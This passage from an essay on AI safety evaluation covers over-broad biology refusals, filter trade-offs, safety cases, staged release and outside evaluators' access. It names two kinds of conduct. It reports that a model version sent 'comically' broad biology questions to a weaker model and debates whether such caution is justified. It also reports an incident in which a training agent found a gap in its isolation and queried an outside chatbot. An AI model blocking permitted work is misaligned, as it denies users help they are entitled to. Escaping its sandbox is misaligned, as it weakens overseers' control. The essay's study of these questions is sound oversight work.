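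Still, no finite set of tests can prove that a dangerous ability is absent. A developer that insisted on such proof would never release anything, even a model that adds little to what a textbook offers. Milder caution can also make a model less useful. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5, the version for general users, handed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, was impressed by the newer model but warned that anyone doing real biology would probably run into its restrictions.

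Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends caution by pointing to the overlap between useful and dangerous biology. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only obviously malicious questions will miss the most capable attackers.

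Suppose that one in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will stop nine or ten malicious ones and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Blocking that many legitimate requests would be absurd if the aim were to prevent rude jokes, but it may be reasonable if the aim is to guard against a weapon that could kill millions, provided that malicious users cannot simply rephrase their requests and that scientists have another way to get answers.

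A company can also correct too much caution more easily than too little. If a filter blocks a researcher, the company can loosen it next month, and the researcher will have lost some time, though the delay matters if the work was urgent medicine. Nobody can recall an engineered disease once it has spread. This difference justifies wide margins in biology, but it is a much weaker reason for them when the harms are smaller or easier to undo.

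### Safety cases and gradual release

A developer can combine these arguments in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The main advantage of a safety case over a list of scores is that its premises are written down, so a critic can challenge them one at a time.

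For example, a company might argue that its model lacks the skill to contribute to a biological attack, and that safeguards would stop an attacker even if the model had the skill. If the claim about skill has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the risk that both fail is 0.5 per cent, provided the failures are independent. But a model that is more capable than its developer believed may also be better at getting round safeguards. If the safeguards' chance of failing against such a model is 50 per cent, the combined risk is 2.5 per cent, five times as high. Orion's engineers faced the same difficulty when they assumed that they could test heat and force separately.

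OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a serious limitation, since evidence from an older model may not apply to the newer model that most needs a safety case.

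In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects against harm, from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, the process has three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving from one to the next. If the evidence does not meet the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
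|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Many more users, tasks and environments, including people who try to misuse it | Alignment, filters and investigation after the event |

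This resembles staged commitment in engineering, in which a team risks more money, equipment or lives only after a less risky step has succeeded. General Atomic planned Orion this way, from struck plates to crewed flights. Both approaches limit the damage from an early mistake and replace some extrapolation with evidence from conditions closer to the target. OpenAI, for instance, reviews the alerts from its staff's use of a model before releasing the model.

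But each wider release of an AI model also changes the target. Staff doing their jobs are poor substitutes for criminals, so a month of internal use without incident is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. Anthropic's latest release has a similar limitation. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Mythos's users can show what the model does for skilled people, which helps set a lower bound on what an attacker could do with it. But Anthropic selects these users for beneficial work, so their good behaviour provides no upper bound.

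The early stages also carry risk. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this limits the damage only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

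### What outside evaluators can see

Companies have an interest in favourable results, so many ask outsiders to test their models too. How much an outsider's result is worth depends on what the company lets them do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. The EU's code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and they propose three levels:

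- Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. Charnock and colleagues consider this suitable for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to different words, and substantial information. They suggest it for significant jumps in capability.
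- White-box access lets evaluators examine the internals fully and retrain the model, with comprehensive information. They suggest it for step changes, or when a decision to release depends on the results.

Each kind of access to a model helps evaluators support particular premises. A version that doesn't refuse requests helps with elicitation, because evaluators can tell whether the model is unable to do a task or only unwilling. Retraining the model and inspecting its internals help them judge whether it tried. Information about the company's own tests lets outsiders look for things the company missed. More time lets them fix faulty tests and try better tools, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

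Better access to a model makes a negative test result more informative. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the tests would detect it 40 per cent of the time, and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 20 per cent. If better access raises the detection rate to 80 per cent, finding nothing lowers it to about 8 per cent. The evaluator could report "we found no dangerous capability" in both cases, so evaluators need to publish their conditions of access along with their results.

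Wider access also has risks, because evaluators could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size from its word probabilities, or misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. A company can also let outsiders study a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the parameters.

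Evaluators need much less access to establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If an outsider with a few days of black-box access gets a model to complete a dangerous task, and others can confirm the result, the company cannot dismiss it on the grounds that the outsider's access was limited.
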